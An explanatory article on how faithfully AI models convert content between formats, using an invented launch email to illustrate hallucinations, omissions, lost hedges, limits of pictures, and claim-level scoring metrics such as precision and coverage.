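# How Faithfully AI Models Convert Content from One Format or Medium to Another

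## What happens to content when a model changes its format

AI format conversion means using a generative model to turn content from one form into another, such as notes into a report, a recording into minutes, a document into a podcast or video, or text into a picture. The source is the content someone gives the model, and the converted version is what the model produces from it. Ordinary office software now includes such tools. In September 2026, Google added a feature to its video editor, Vids, that turns documents and PDF files into narrated video summaries, and suggested using it for training material, meeting notes and long reports (Google, 2026).

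People watch such a summary largely so that they don't have to read the document, which leaves them badly placed to notice what the model changed. Faithfulness is the agreement of the converted version with its source, whether or not the source is true. It can fail in quite small ways, and a short source shows them best. Suppose a project manager sends this (invented) email:

> The launch moves from 12 May to 19 May because two of the five test sites reported faults. Legal has not yet approved the new label. If approval comes after 15 May, we will probably launch online only. The budget stays at £40,000.

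A claim is one statement small enough that a reader can call it supported or unsupported on its own. The email contains eight:

1. The old launch date is 12 May.
2. The new launch date is 19 May.
3. There are five test sites.
4. Two of them reported faults.
5. The faults are the reason for the new date.
6. Legal has not yet approved the new label.
7. If approval comes after 15 May, the launch will probably be online only.
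8. The budget stays at £40,000.

There are other ways to split the email into claims. Claim 7 contains a condition, a hedge and an outcome, but splitting it further would produce the claim "the launch will be online only", which the email does not support. Claim 5 only links other claims, and a model can keep both dates and both numbers and still lose the link.

### From source to finished product

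Systems that convert content into sound or video usually write text first. In *Google Vids will turn your boring documents into videos*, Gangwar (2026) described a new Vids feature that goes through a document, writes a script, adds narration, and then combines these with AI-generated images and backgrounds to make the video. The text a system writes between the source and the final product is an intermediate script. In a podcast generator, it is the transcript that synthetic voices read aloud, and in an image generator, it can be a prompt.

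*ResearchStudio-Reel* (Dai, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) documents a longer pipeline that turns a research paper into a poster, a talk video and a blog article. An extraction stage reads the PDF once, and no later stage reopens it. This stage saves the full text and the figures, and writes a summary under nine headings: problem, motivation, contribution, method, dataset, key result, ablation (tests with parts of the method removed), headline numbers and takeaway. Each heading gets a short passage of narration. The video stage turns the narration into a script, estimates how long it will take to speak, and has it rewritten if the estimate misses the target length. The slides come next, followed by one clip of synthetic speech per section, then the captions and the finished video.

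Content can be lost at each of these points. At the reading stage, the model can misread the source or skip part of it. None of the nine headings above is for a paper's limitations, so a limitation reaches the narration only if the model puts it in another section. The saved full text would still contain an omitted limitation, but the video script starts from the narration passages. At the scripting stage, a target length limits how much detail fits.

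Rendering can also introduce errors. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI tools for research, lists timing, unclear speech, mismatched visuals and duration limits as sources of error in videos, in addition to the choice of content. In a video of the launch email, a slide could still show 12 May while the voice gives 19 May. A generated picture of a test site has to show a building, although the email describes none, and forced additions like this need their own rules. Google warns on its help page for Vids that generated images may not represent real-world situations.

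Automatic checks at the end of a pipeline often don't compare the output with the source. In Dai and colleagues' system, the release checks for the video cover sound, captions, duration, highlight timing and slide layout, but none compares the narration with the paper. *Bespoke* (2026), a system for lecture videos, has a second model check that each slide is readable and matches its plan. A slide can therefore pass even if its plan departs from the source.

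How much of this a user can inspect depends on the product and sometimes on a setting. McNeal (2026), in *Google is giving you more creative control over Gemini Notebook's video overviews*, reported in October that Gemini Notebook, a Google tool for working with one's own documents, normally goes straight from the prompt to the final product, and that a new mode would walk users through the steps in between. Google's *Generate Video Overviews in Gemini Notebook* describes a switch that lets the user review "producer notes" before the final rendering. A script is much easier than a video to compare with a document, but a correct script doesn't guarantee a correct video. In one Vids workflow, users can change the generated narration only by deleting the audio track and generating a new one from the script panel, so someone who corrects a date in the script but forgets the audio still publishes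 the wrong date.

### Hallucination, omission and shifts of meaning

Here is a voiceover that a model might plausibly write for the launch email:

> Our launch is moving from 12 May to 19 May because two of our five test sites reported faults. Engineers have fixed them. Legal has not yet approved the new label, and if approval comes after 15 May, we will launch online only.

The first six claims are preserved. The sentence about the engineers is a hallucination, meaning content in the converted version that the source contradicts or does not support. An omission is source content that should have been kept but was not, so the missing budget counts as one if the people who need the video need the budget. Claim 7 has lost its "probably", so a likely outcome is now presented as certain.

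The usual division of hallucinations into intrinsic and extrinsic goes back to *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020). A hallucination is intrinsic if the model misrepresents material from the source, and extrinsic if the model adds material from outside it. Later authors have sharpened this into a logical test. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) treats a claim that the source contradicts as the standard intrinsic case, and a claim that the source neither supports nor contradicts as extrinsic. By this test, "Three of the five test sites reported faults" would be intrinsic because it contradicts the email, while the engineers' repair is extrinsic because the email doesn't mention repairs. The two versions of the distinction don't match perfectly. One of the 2020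 examples of an intrinsic error is a summary that calls Sadiq Khan a former mayor of London. The later test would class it as extrinsic because the article, as Maynez and colleagues describe it, neither confirmed nor denied the claim.

Anything a reader can infer from the source counts as supported. For example, the phrase "a delay of one week" in a voiceover is supported even if the source email gives only the old and new dates, because a reader can work out the delay from them.

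The missing "probably" is harder to classify. A strict checker could call it a hallucination, because the email doesn't support the certain version, or an omission, because a word was left out. Some error typologies have separate categories for such cases. *Mycelium* (2026), a review of research on hallucination detection, lists several from a scheme for summaries of dialogue: an opinion stated as fact, an error of tense or modality (how certain or necessary something is), and a "nuanced meaning shift". These errors are easy to miss because every noun and number in the sentence is right. Small changes in meaning can also accumulate over several conversions, which is called drift. For example, a second model that summarises the video might shorten its last sentence to "the launch will be online only", which leaves out the condition as well as the "probably".

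Faithfulness is also different from factual correctness. Suppose the project manager wrote that two sites had reported faults, when in fact three had. A video that gives the number as two is faithful but factually wrong. Giving the correct number would make the video unfaithful, and it would mislead a viewer who relied on it to learn what the manager wrote.

*On Improving Faithfulness of Podcasts from Documents* (Dutta, Dhamecha and Shivaswamy, 2026) describes a real case in which a model added content while changing the format. NotebookLM, Google's podcast generator, was given the 2017 paper *Attention Is All You Need*, and the resulting transcript mentioned ChatGPT as part of the paper's legacy. This is true in hindsight, but it isn't in the paper, which was published before ChatGPT existed.

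Valjakka and colleagues define the difference formally for question answering, where a short reference answer takes the place of the source. Under strict faithfulness, an answer counts as hallucinated if the reference does not support at least one of its claims. Under factual correctness, it counts as hallucinated only if it makes a claim that the reference contradicts or a specific claim that is untrue. The two tests give the same result for a correct answer alone, a correct answer with a false detail added, and a wrong answer. A correct answer with a true detail added fails only the faithfulness test, and the ChatGPT remark is this kind of addition.

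### Why content gets lost or added

Compression is the most obvious cause, since a poster or a two-minute video cannot hold a long paper, and the material cut is not always the least important. The poster stage that Dai and colleagues built measures how full each panel is and edits it accordingly. Below 70%, it adds a reserve paragraph or an optional section. Between 70% and 90%, it pads the prose or enlarges a graphic. Between 98% and 110%, it tightens the wording, and above 110% it drops a supplementary paragraph or an optional section. Whether a reader gets a given detail therefore depends on panel height. As an optional safeguard, a separate model must still be able to answer questions about the paper from the poster alone. The padding deserves as much suspicion as the cuts, because a model that has to fill space without new material from the source may add its own.

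That material comes from training. What a language model learned in training competes with the document it is converting. *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (2026) notes that the supplied text may conflict with knowledge the model acquired in pretraining, but a model can add material even without an outright conflict. Messages about a delayed launch very often go on to reassure people that someone is fixing the problem, so "engineers have already fixed them" is a natural next sentence for a model trained on thousands of such messages.

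Genre also leads models to add content. Maynez and colleagues had annotators compare 500 BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, some by four neural systems and some by the journalists who wrote the articles. In 76.9% of the journalists' summaries, all three annotators agreed on at least one hallucinated word. The rate for the best system was 73.1%. Those systems are long obsolete, but the journalists' figure reflects the genre. Their summaries were the articles' opening sentences, which supply context that the rest of the article leaves out, such as the year 2016 in a story about London's mayoral election. A model trained on such pairs learns to add information, but that doesn't teach it to add true information. Over 90% of the systems' extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous.

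A lecture also needs a worked example that its audience will care about, and *Bespoke* adds one deliberately. Its source text on a machine-learning algorithm uses the iris dataset (a classic table of flower measurements), but the generated narration uses an example with 2,000 heart-failure patients instead. That may well be better for teaching hospital staff, but the source does not contain it, and whether it is acceptable depends on what the person who requested the conversion permitted.

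A model can misperceive a source that reaches it as an image or a recording. For text in images, however, two studies from 2026 suggest that the main problem is reasoning after the text has been read. *Seeing Isn't Enough* (2026) gave models the same mathematics problems as text and as pictures of that text. As a control, the models also transcribed the picture and then worked from their own transcript. The transcripts were accurate, which suggests that the models could read the problems but reasoned worse from the pictures. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) found a likely mechanism. On a set of arithmetic word problems, the model Qwen3-VL-8B mostly stopped showing its working when it received an image, writing an average of 32 characters per answer, compared with 617 when it received text. Across the models in the study, calculation errors made up a larger share of the mistakes with images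 than with text, while the share of factual recall errors hardly changed. Neither study tested format conversion itself, but they give some reason to expect that a model could copy every figure from a scanned budget correctly and then report the wrong total.

### What a later step cannot get back

Information theory has a result that applies to every pipeline of this kind, the data processing inequality. In plain words, a later step cannot recover what an earlier step discarded. It can only guess. Formally, let X be the source, Y the script and Z the video, and suppose that the system makes Z from Y alone, without another look at X. Then

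I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y),

where I, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one thing narrows down the other. The video can carry at most as much information about the email as the script does, however good the video model is.

Suppose the script includes "some of our five test sites reported faults". If "some" means more than one but not all, the number could be two, three or four. A later model that has to put a number on a slide must guess, and if the three are equally likely, it will be wrong two times in three. Even when it is right, nobody can tell from the slide that the number was a guess.

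*RAVEN* (2026) gives an everyday example from systems that store what a camera sees as written captions. A captioning model may describe a photograph of chicken thighs as "meat in a refrigerator", and a later search for "chicken thighs" can miss the photograph because the caption omits the kind of meat. *Position* (2025) makes a similar argument about models that internally translate images into a text-like representation before reasoning. It proves that if the translation loses relevant information, later reasoning cannot reduce the error below a certain minimum. The paper assumes that such loss occurs in tasks that depend on fine spatial detail.

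The inequality sets only an upper limit, and systems can fall short of it. In the arithmetic experiment, training the models to write out their reasoning from images closed much of the gap, which was possible because the problem was fully legible in the image.

A pipeline that reopens the source at the rendering stage escapes the limit that the script would otherwise set. A model trained on the source also partly escapes it, which may be the case for a famous paper but not for an email a manager sent this morning. When a fact is missing from everything the system still holds, the system can honestly either go back to the source or leave the fact out. In their blog stage, Dai and colleagues chose to leave out any hard fact that the inputs lack, such as a paper's venue or an author's affiliation.

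## Deciding what must survive and what may be added

The quality of the voiceover for the launch email depends on who will use it. The voiceover kept only the first six of the email's eight claims intact. A checker could measure its coverage, the share of the source's required claims that appear in the converted version. Coverage is 75% if the finance team needs all eight claims, but 100% if the staff at the test sites need only the new date and the label's approval status. Until someone writes down the required claims, nobody can tell an omission from a sensible cut, and two checkers can reach different scores without either making a mistake.

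Additions also need a rule. Read literally, the definition of a hallucination would include every front door in a picture of the test sites, because the manager didn't describe any doors.

The name of a task doesn't settle what must survive the conversion or what may be added. Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran (2022) point out in *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks* that "text-to-image" specifies only the input and output media. "Text-to-text" would be just as vague without specifying translation, paraphrase or summary. Their example prompt, "a painting of a horse", could call for a horse in a painterly style or a room with a framed painting in it, and someone has to choose between these readings before either picture can be called wrong.

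### What a format forces and what it cannot express

Formats differ in how much they let an author leave open. Stenning and Oberlander (1995) argued in *A Cognitive Theory of Graphical and Linguistic Reasoning* that graphics limit abstraction, and that this limit helps make them easy to process. They had already set out the idea, which they call specificity, in *Implementing Logics in Diagrams* (1992). A system of representation is specific if its users have to supply certain kinds of information, such as where things are, even when they don't have it. In their example, taken from the philosopher George Berkeley, a drawn triangle has to be irregular, isosceles or equilateral, while the word "triangle" covers them all. In Ainsworth's example, from *Multi-Representational Learning* (2025), an author can write that the knife is by the fork without deciding how many prongs the fork has, but has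 to decide in order to draw it.

In the strictest systems, each diagram fits exactly one state of affairs. The sentence "two of the five test sites reported faults" can be true in ten ways, one for each possible pair of sites. A picture of five recognisable sites with two marked shows only one of the ten. Conventions can restore some of the lost abstraction, such as using five identical icons with a note that their order means nothing. But Stenning and Oberlander add that such conventions don't guarantee that every set of possibilities can be shown in a single diagram.

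Other formats besides pictures also force additions by requiring specific details. A spreadsheet with a "launch channel" column that accepts only "shops" or "online" has no place for "probably online, if approval is late". A synthetic voice has to stress some word in every sentence, and the stress can suggest a contrast the writer never intended.

A second idea helps describe what a conversion loses. Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, call two representations informationally equivalent if a reader can infer all the information in each from the other. Computational equivalence also requires that anything quick and easy to infer from one is quick and easy to infer from the other. A table of coordinates and a graph of the same points hold the same information, but people spot the peak much faster on the graph. Waszek (2022), in *Informational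 equivalence but computational differences?*, compares this difference to storing the same data in a computer in several ways, each suited to different processing.

That is also usually why people convert content. They want the same information in a form that is easier to use. Full equivalence is too strict a standard, though. A two-minute summary of a long report fails it by design, and any picture with a door in it also fails, because nobody can infer the door from the email. Splitting the definition into two one-way questions is more practical. Can the audience infer every required claim from the converted version? And can a reader of the source find support in it for everything the converted version reports?

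Negation is a hard case for both questions. In *Visual representation of negation*, Sato, Mineshima and Ueda (2021) collected 111 manga images that express a negation, hid the lettering, and asked people to describe them. Something was absent in 87 of the images, and in 49 of these viewers mentioned the absence significantly more often than they did for comparison images. In the other 24, a thing lacked a property or failed to do something, and viewers recognised this in only 8. Without help from neighbouring panels or special symbols, the numbers were 16 and 1. Viewers understood an image of a toilet with no paper because people expect paper there. A follow-up that added photographs, *Can Negation Be Depicted?* (2023), also found that people read some images as negative. "Not yet approved" is a missing property, and few viewers expect a label to carry a particular mark of approval, so they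 probably won't recognise that approval is missing from a picture of the bare label.

Image generators also tend to draw what the prompt rules out. *NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven openly available model configurations. When a prompt asked for an object in a given colour, 85.0% of the images were right, but when it asked for any colour except that one, only 31.3% were. In *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts* (Gautam, Bharati and colleagues, 2026), people inspected images from FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image-2512 and still saw the unwanted content in 87.3% of them. Two closed models from 2025, GPT-Image-1.5 and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image, did better than the open ones on an automatic score, but reached only about 0.09, where 1 is perfect compliance. That score contains errors, and human raters counted more clean successes than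 it recorded. The benchmark also covers only negations that a viewer could see in a single image, which excludes "not yet approved".

Conditions are no easier to draw. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Diagrams* (2001) gives "it is either raining or not raining" as an example of information that is hard to picture. The email's condition is similar in form, since either approval comes by 15 May or the launch will probably be online only. Leonhard Euler, who drew sets as circles, sometimes needed three separate diagrams for one pair of premises. Charles Peirce later joined symbols with a line to mean "or". A storyboard can show alternatives with a split screen or a forked path, but viewers will mistake the two branches for two events unless the word "if" appears somewhere.

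Diagrams can even force a false claim. Suppose a job requires four skills, and each of four employees lacks a different one. For any three skills, some employee has them all, but nobody has all four. If someone draws each skill as a circle, every three circles must overlap to show these employees, and a theorem of geometry says that all four circles then overlap too. The drawing therefore has a region for an employee with all four skills, and a reader who trusts it will conclude that such an employee exists.

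John Venn objected that Euler's circles show "the actual relation of classes to each other" rather than our imperfect knowledge of it. The same problem arises when a hedged statement is turned into a diagram. Venn's own diagrams could leave a relation open, but Peirce noted that they couldn't represent probabilities. A designer could use a dotted outline for "probably", but writing the word is quicker and doesn't require viewers to know a convention.

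Pictures convey some quantities better than others. A picture can convey a small count if its layout lets people count the objects, which Hutchinson and colleagues ask of a system that has to draw "eight tall buildings". If the text gives a vague quantity such as "several sites", the system has to choose a specific number to draw. A picture can show a large sum such as £40,000 only as money, and viewers won't count the notes to find the amount.

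### The launch email as four shots

Suppose a designer turns the email into the storyboard below. The numbers in the last column refer to the eight claims.

| Shot | Forced additions | Chosen additions | What needs words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A page for May, with an arrow from 12 to 19 | Size, colours and lettering of the page | Weekdays; a hand with a pen | That these are launch dates (1, 2) |
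| 2. Five test sites, two with a warning sign | The look of a site; which two have the sign | Smoke; a worried engineer | "Test sites" and "reported" (3, 4); "because" (5) |
| 3. The new label on a desk | Shape, colour and layout of the label | A lawyer; a rubber stamp | "Legal has not yet approved" (6) |
| 4. A laptop open at an online shop, next to a stack of coins | The look of the laptop and of the shop page; the number of coins | A closed shop behind it; a smiling customer | "If approval comes after 15 May", "probably" and "only" (7); "stays at £40,000" (8) |

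With the sound off and no captions, a viewer would learn that something moved from 12 to 19 May and that two out of five places have some sort of trouble. They would miss the approval, the condition, the hedge and the budget. The cause would also be unclear, because the faults come after the calendar and a viewer could just as well conclude that they appeared after the date had moved.

Whether an addition is forced depends on the shot. A calendar with weekday columns has to put 12 May on some weekday, which narrows down the year even though the manager gave none. A page with only the dates avoids this, so the table lists the weekdays as a choice. When a forced addition looks risky, a plainer shot is worth trying before writing a rule for the addition.

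The chosen additions do more damage here than the forced ones. Smoke makes the fault look like a fire. A red cross stamped on the label suggests that approval was refused, when it is only pending, and a closed shop makes the online-only launch look settled. Showing a lawyer forces further additions, because a person in a picture has an age, a skin colour and an expression. An icon of a sheet of paper would serve the same purpose with far fewer additions.

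### Writing the standard

The person who orders the conversion can write the standard in four steps, ideally before seeing any output, because it is tempting to accept whatever a polished video contains.

1. Name the audience and what they will do with the converted version, then list the claims they need. Keep a condition or hedge inside the claim that it limits, as in claim 7.
2. Grade each claim by the harm its loss or distortion would do. It helps to ask what a viewer would do wrongly, and what it would cost to undo. Two graders will not always agree on severity, so write the reason next to the grade.
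3. State which additions are allowed and which things must not appear.
4. State which claims must stay as words, and whether they belong on screen, in the narration or in both. Narration doesn't reach people who watch with the sound off, and captions don't reach people who only listen.

For regional sales staff who book venues for launch events, the result might look like this:

| Claim | Harm if lost or changed | Where it must appear |
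|---|---|---|
| New date, 19 May (2) | High: staff book the wrong day | Caption and narration |
| Legal has not yet approved the label (6) | High: staff hand out samples with an unapproved label | Caption and narration, including "not yet" |
| Probably online only if approval comes after 15 May (7) | High: staff pay for venues they can't use, or cancel ones they need | Narration, and a single caption with "if" and "probably" |
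| Old date, 12 May (1) | Medium: staff take 19 May for an extra event | Narration or picture |
| Faults at two of five sites as the reason (3, 4, 5) | Low: staff can't explain the delay | Narration |
| Budget stays at £40,000 (8) | None for this audience | May go |

For the finance team, the budget would move to the top. The single caption for claim 7 matters because people will share screenshots of a frame that reads "Online only" without the narration that qualified it.

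The allowed additions for this video could be plain icons for the sites, a blank label and a generic laptop. Prohibited additions would include people, smoke, repair work, stamps and closed shops.

*NegT2IBench* shows one way to write such a list. For every prompt, Elfatairy and colleagues recorded which objects had to appear, which statements had to be true and which had to be false. Their checker looks for the objects first, because otherwise a model could satisfy "a non-wooden bench" by leaving out the bench. Similarly, "no stamp on the label" should count as met only if the label is in the shot.

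Their results also suggest that it is safer to phrase the entries positively, as in "Is there a stamp on the label? No" rather than "Is the label unstamped? Yes". They asked eight vision-language models about the images, sometimes in a positive form ("is the bench wooden?", where the right answer is "no") and sometimes in a negated form ("is the bench non-wooden?"). All eight models agreed less with human raters on the negated form, by 1.3 to 18.8 points on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement.

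A similar rule helps with image prompts. Gautam and colleagues found that the open models handled opposites ("dirty" for "clean") better than "no" or "not". FLUX.2, for instance, scored 0.058 with opposites and 0.027 with "no" or "not". "An empty yard" is therefore a better prompt than "a yard with no people", but both scores are so low that someone still has to check the picture. Generated infographics can also contain misprinted words and figures, which is a reason to add the captions afterwards as ordinary text.

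### Additions that viewers take as reported

One could still object that if faithfulness means agreement with the source, and every picture contains details that the source lacks, then no picture is faithful and the word is useless across media. Hutchinson and colleagues describe an ideal that shows how demanding this strict reading is. They suggest that, other things being equal, a picture is better if it is consistent with all the situations that fit the description and no others. They accept that this is often impossible. If the description says that a man "picked up the bat", the picture has to show either an animal or a piece of sports equipment. Their more practical alternative is to generate a varied set of images that covers the possible readings, but a video with three seconds for a test site has room for only one image.

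A better reply is to sort additions by whether a viewer would think they came from the source. Geometers have worked this way since antiquity. Every triangle drawn for a proof has particular angles, but the proof holds for all triangles. The ancient commentator Proclus explained that geometers use the drawn figure only as an example of its kind and ignore its size. The philosopher Ken Manders, whose analysis the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, found that Euclid consistently relies on the diagram for features that survive a slight distortion, such as one region lying inside another, and leaves exact equalities to the text. Readers who know this rule aren't misled by the drawing's other features.

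Viewers of a cartoon follow a looser version of this rule. Hardly anyone who sees a green door on a cartoon test site will think the manager wrote about the door's color, but many who see engineers repairing the door will think the manager wrote about the repair. A simple test is to show the video to a few people from the intended audience who have not read the email and ask them what the manager wrote. If an answer has no support in the email, the video has misled them, whether the detail behind that answer was forced or chosen.

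However, the result depends on who is watching. Larkin and Simon describe how a chess expert sees an open file, a clear line of squares towards the opponent's side, where a beginner sees only empty squares. Similarly, where other viewers see just a building in the second shot, the head of a test site might recognise it as her own, notice the warning sign and conclude that her site is one of the two.

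Some harmful additions pass this test. Hutchinson and colleagues expect that a request for "a boss addressing workers" might produce a male boss. No viewer would conclude that the writer had specified a man, so the picture counts as faithful. But a company that publishes hundreds of such pictures reinforces a stereotype, so it needs a separate rule for them.

The reply fails most seriously for photorealistic images of real events. People treat a photograph as a record of what was in front of the camera, so they can take any detail in it as fact. In a generated photograph of a real factory fire, the height of the flames, the number of fire engines and the faces in the crowd all become claims about that fire. The height is still false even though the model had to draw flames of some height. Hutchinson and colleagues warn that viewers may believe fake photorealistic images more readily than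 readers believe fake text, but they did not measure this. A label such as "AI-generated" doesn't fix the problem, because it doesn't show which details came from the source. For real events, the standard should therefore rule out photorealistic generation and require actual photographs or pictures that plainly show less, such as maps, diagrams or stick figures.

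## Scoring a converted text claim by claim

Once someone has listed the required claims and the permitted additions, a checker can put numbers on a converted version. Suppose a model turns the launch email into a short narrative for a newsletter:

> We had planned to launch on 12 May. Then two of our five test sites reported faults, which pushed the date back a week, to 19 May. The news disappointed the team, but engineers have fixed the faults. Legal has not yet approved the new label, and if approval comes after 15 May, we will launch online only.

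The narrative makes ten claims, and the email supports seven of them:

| Claim in the narrative | Does the email support it? | Email claim it carries |
|---|---|---|
| The old date was 12 May | Yes | 1 |
| The new date is 19 May | Yes | 2 |
| The delay is one week | Yes, by subtraction | None |
| There are five test sites | Yes | 3 |
| Two of them reported faults | Yes | 4 |
| The faults caused the delay | Yes | 5 |
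| The news disappointed the team | No | None |
| Engineers have fixed the faults | No | None |
| Legal has not yet approved the new label | Yes | 6 |
| After a late approval, the launch will be online only | No | None (7 without its "probably") |

Claim precision is the share of claims in the converted version that the source supports. If the readers need all eight of the email's claims, then

claim precision = supported claims ÷ all claims in the narrative = 7 ÷ 10 = 0.70

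coverage = required claims carried ÷ all required claims = 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75

The numerators differ because the one-week delay is a supported claim that carries nothing new from the email.

Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026) point out in *TriQua* that precision alone rewards short outputs. For example, the sentence "The launch is on 19 May" has a precision of 1 but a coverage of 0.125. In *Beyond Precision*, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) define a similar pair of scores for factual correctness, using retrieved documents in place of a source, and combine them into F1, their harmonic mean. The narrative has an F1 of 0.72. A text with its precision and coverage swapped would have the same F1 but need different repairs, so it is better to report both scores.

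Some metrics don't use a list of required claims. They set a target number K and compute min(S ÷ K, 1), where S is the number of supported claims. *FactCorrector* (2026) sets out this formula. With K = 8, the narrative scores 0.875, and adding a trivial supported claim, such as "the new date is in May", would raise the score to 1 even though the budget would still be missing. Anyone who converts a document has the source and can write a list of required claims instead.

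### How the automatic metrics work

Checking ten claims by hand takes a few minutes, but a thousand newsletters would take weeks, so researchers have automated the comparison in several ways. The older methods don't compare individual claims.

The simplest measure is word overlap. ROUGE, from 2004, counts the words and word sequences that a summary shares with a human-written reference summary. Without a reference, one can count the words shared with the source. A low score may mean that the text is off topic. But every rewording also lowers the score, and format conversion consists mostly of rewording, while a wrong digit barely changes the score. *Attributable by Construction* (2026) gives ROUGE scores for reference only, because they correlate weakly with faithfulness.

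Embedding similarity handles rewording better. BERTScore, from 2019, turns each word or word piece into a list of numbers that reflects its context. It then matches each one with its closest counterpart in the other text and averages the similarities. This method rates "postponed" and "delayed" as similar, but it also rates "12 May" and "19 May" as similar, because dates appear in similar contexts.

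Entailment models classify whether one text follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. SummaC, from 2022, splits the source and the summary into sentences and uses such a model to score each summary sentence against each source sentence. Its simpler version keeps the highest score for each summary sentence and averages them. This can catch the wrong date and the invented repair. It can also give a low score to a correct sentence whose evidence lies in two distant parts of the source, and it doesn't detect a missing budget, because leaving something out doesn't make any sentence in the summary false.

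Question answering compares the two texts indirectly. A model writes questions from the converted version and checks whether the source gives the same answers. QAGS and FEQA, which *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026) describes briefly, work roughly like this. For example, "Who fixed the faults?" can be answered from the narrative but not from the email, which shows that the email doesn't support the repair. Questions written from the source would instead test how much of its content the converted version kept. Either way, the method can only find errors in content that the questions cover.

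Software can automate the table above by splitting a text into claims and verifying each one. FActScore (2023) has a language model split a biography into atomic facts, each a short sentence with one piece of information, and checks them against Wikipedia. SAFE and VeriScore, both from 2024, extended the method. These metrics measure factual correctness, but the same procedure measures claim precision if the claims are checked against the source instead of Wikipedia. It is especially useful to editors because it identifies the faulty claim. It can still pass a text that misleads through order or emphasis, since it checks the claims one at a time.

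A judge can also give a graded score, as in G-Eval (2023), which prompts a language model to rate a text against a written rubric. A judge that reads both texts in full can respond to emphasis and tone, which claim lists lose. But a rating of 4 out of 5 doesn't show an editor what to fix, and judges often miss omissions.

Automatic scores can also change when the facts do not. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, rewrote summaries of stories, legal judgments and scientific papers in seven ways that should preserve the facts, such as paraphrasing and replacing words with synonyms. Each of the six metrics they tested, including two forms of SummaC, gave different scores to some of the rewrites than to the originals. UniEval, a trained evaluator, handled logically equivalent negations poorly in all three domains,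 and AlignScore's scores dropped sharply on paraphrased legal summaries. Scores from MiniCheck, a small model trained to check claims, changed very little overall, though it also handled negations poorly.

*Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) applies a similar test to judges. A judge's score should stay the same after a paraphrase and change after an edit that alters the meaning. Before relying on a judge, a reader can easily try this on ten outputs by making one paraphrase of each and one copy with a wrong date, then checking which scores change.

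### What happens to the missing "probably"

The email's sentence "If approval comes after 15 May, we will probably launch online only" has twelve words. The narrative repeats eleven of them and adds none, so word overlap gives a precision of 11/11, a recall of 11/12 and an F1 of 0.96. A faithful rewording, "Should approval arrive later than 15 May, an online-only launch is likely," has thirteen words, counting "online-only" as two. It shares six with the email, so its F1 is 0.48, half the score of the narrative's unfaithful version.

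An entailment test checks whether the narrative's sentence must be true whenever the email's sentence is. It need not be, because "probably" allows for a launch in shops as well. The correct label is "neither", and the claim counts as unsupported.

The score also depends on the direction of the entailment test, though. Someone who accepts "we will launch online only" would normally also accept that an online-only launch is probable. Jafari and colleagues count a fact as covered if the output entails or expresses it. By that rule, the narrative covers claim 7 and coverage rises to 0.875. Requiring entailment in both directions is safer for claims with a hedge or a condition.

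A trained model may not apply the test this strictly. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied how rewriting changes expressed certainty. Older trained models that rated each text separately gave uniformly high certainty scores and failed to detect shifts reliably. The study instead used GPT-5.4-mini to compare the two texts side by side, twice, with the order reversed the second time. Its verdicts correlated with the average human judgement at 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement. The average individual annotator reached only 0.34, so people evidently find these shifts hard to judge too.

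The error is common in 2026 models. When Belem and colleagues asked models to rewrite scientific findings as if for *The New York Times*, expressed certainty changed in 46.1% of GPT-5.4's sentences, 55.7% of Claude Opus 4.7's and 69.5% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's. In a paraphrasing task, a smaller Gemini model turned "may be strongest" into "is strongest". But the rates depend heavily on the threshold. Across the five models in the main experiment, news rewriting changed certainty in 44.3% to 75.3% of sentences when any shift counted, and in 4.3% to 15.6% when only clear shifts counted. A quick extra check is to search the source for words such as "probably" and "may" and compare each passage with the converted text.

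### How finely to split the claims

The narrative's precision of 0.70 depends on how the text is split into claims. The same text scores 0.50 when split by sentence, because two of the four sentences contain something unsupported. If the splitter merges the three claims about dates into one and the two about test sites into another, four of the remaining seven claims are supported, and precision is 0.57.

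Without guidance on how to split a text into claims, models do it differently. In *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o extracted an average of 22.4 claims per article and Gemma-27b extracted 14.0. Precision figures from studies with different splitters are therefore hard to compare, and a team that tracks its own scores should use the same splitter each time.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the trade-off in claim size with the sentence "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." Scored as a single claim, the whole sentence fails if only the year is wrong. Split into the smallest pieces, it produces "France has a population of 64.5 million", which nobody can verify properly without the year and the exclusion. Their system keeps the qualifiers attached to the core statement but scores each part separately, so a sentence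 with only the year wrong still gets credit for two of its three parts. On 157 biographies, with the model Qwen3.5-397B, its scores differed from human scores by 0.082 on average, a small improvement on VeriScore's 0.090. Partial credit works less well for a dropped hedge than for a wrong year, because a missing word leaves no part to mark as wrong.

*CREDENCE* (2026) cites evidence that the best claim size depends on the model that verifies the claims. A sensible default is to split the text into the smallest claims that keep their meaning on their own.

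The splitter can also introduce errors. If it drops "probably" from a source claim, a narrative that states the claim as certain will match the list, and the score will not reflect the error. *DecMetrics* (2025) checks for this with an entailment model, which tests whether the pieces together still cover the original statement. For a short source, a person can check the list by reading it.

### True additions and harmful losses

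*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) checks the claims in summaries against the source and web pages together. NotebookLM's remark about ChatGPT in a podcast on a 2017 paper would count as correct under that rule. The rule suits a study of factual correctness, but in a conversion it hides the additions that a reader might wrongly attribute to the source's author.

It is better to count true but unsupported claims against precision and label them separately. Jafari and colleagues use three labels, "supported", "contradicted" and "not supported", which at least separate a wrong date from an invented repair. The scorer can exclude a claim that the standard explicitly permits. If the newsletter's editor allows a line of descriptive detail, such as the team's disappointment, precision becomes 7 ÷ 9, or 0.78.

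Coverage can take harm into account with weights:

weighted coverage = total weight of the required claims carried ÷ total weight of all required claims

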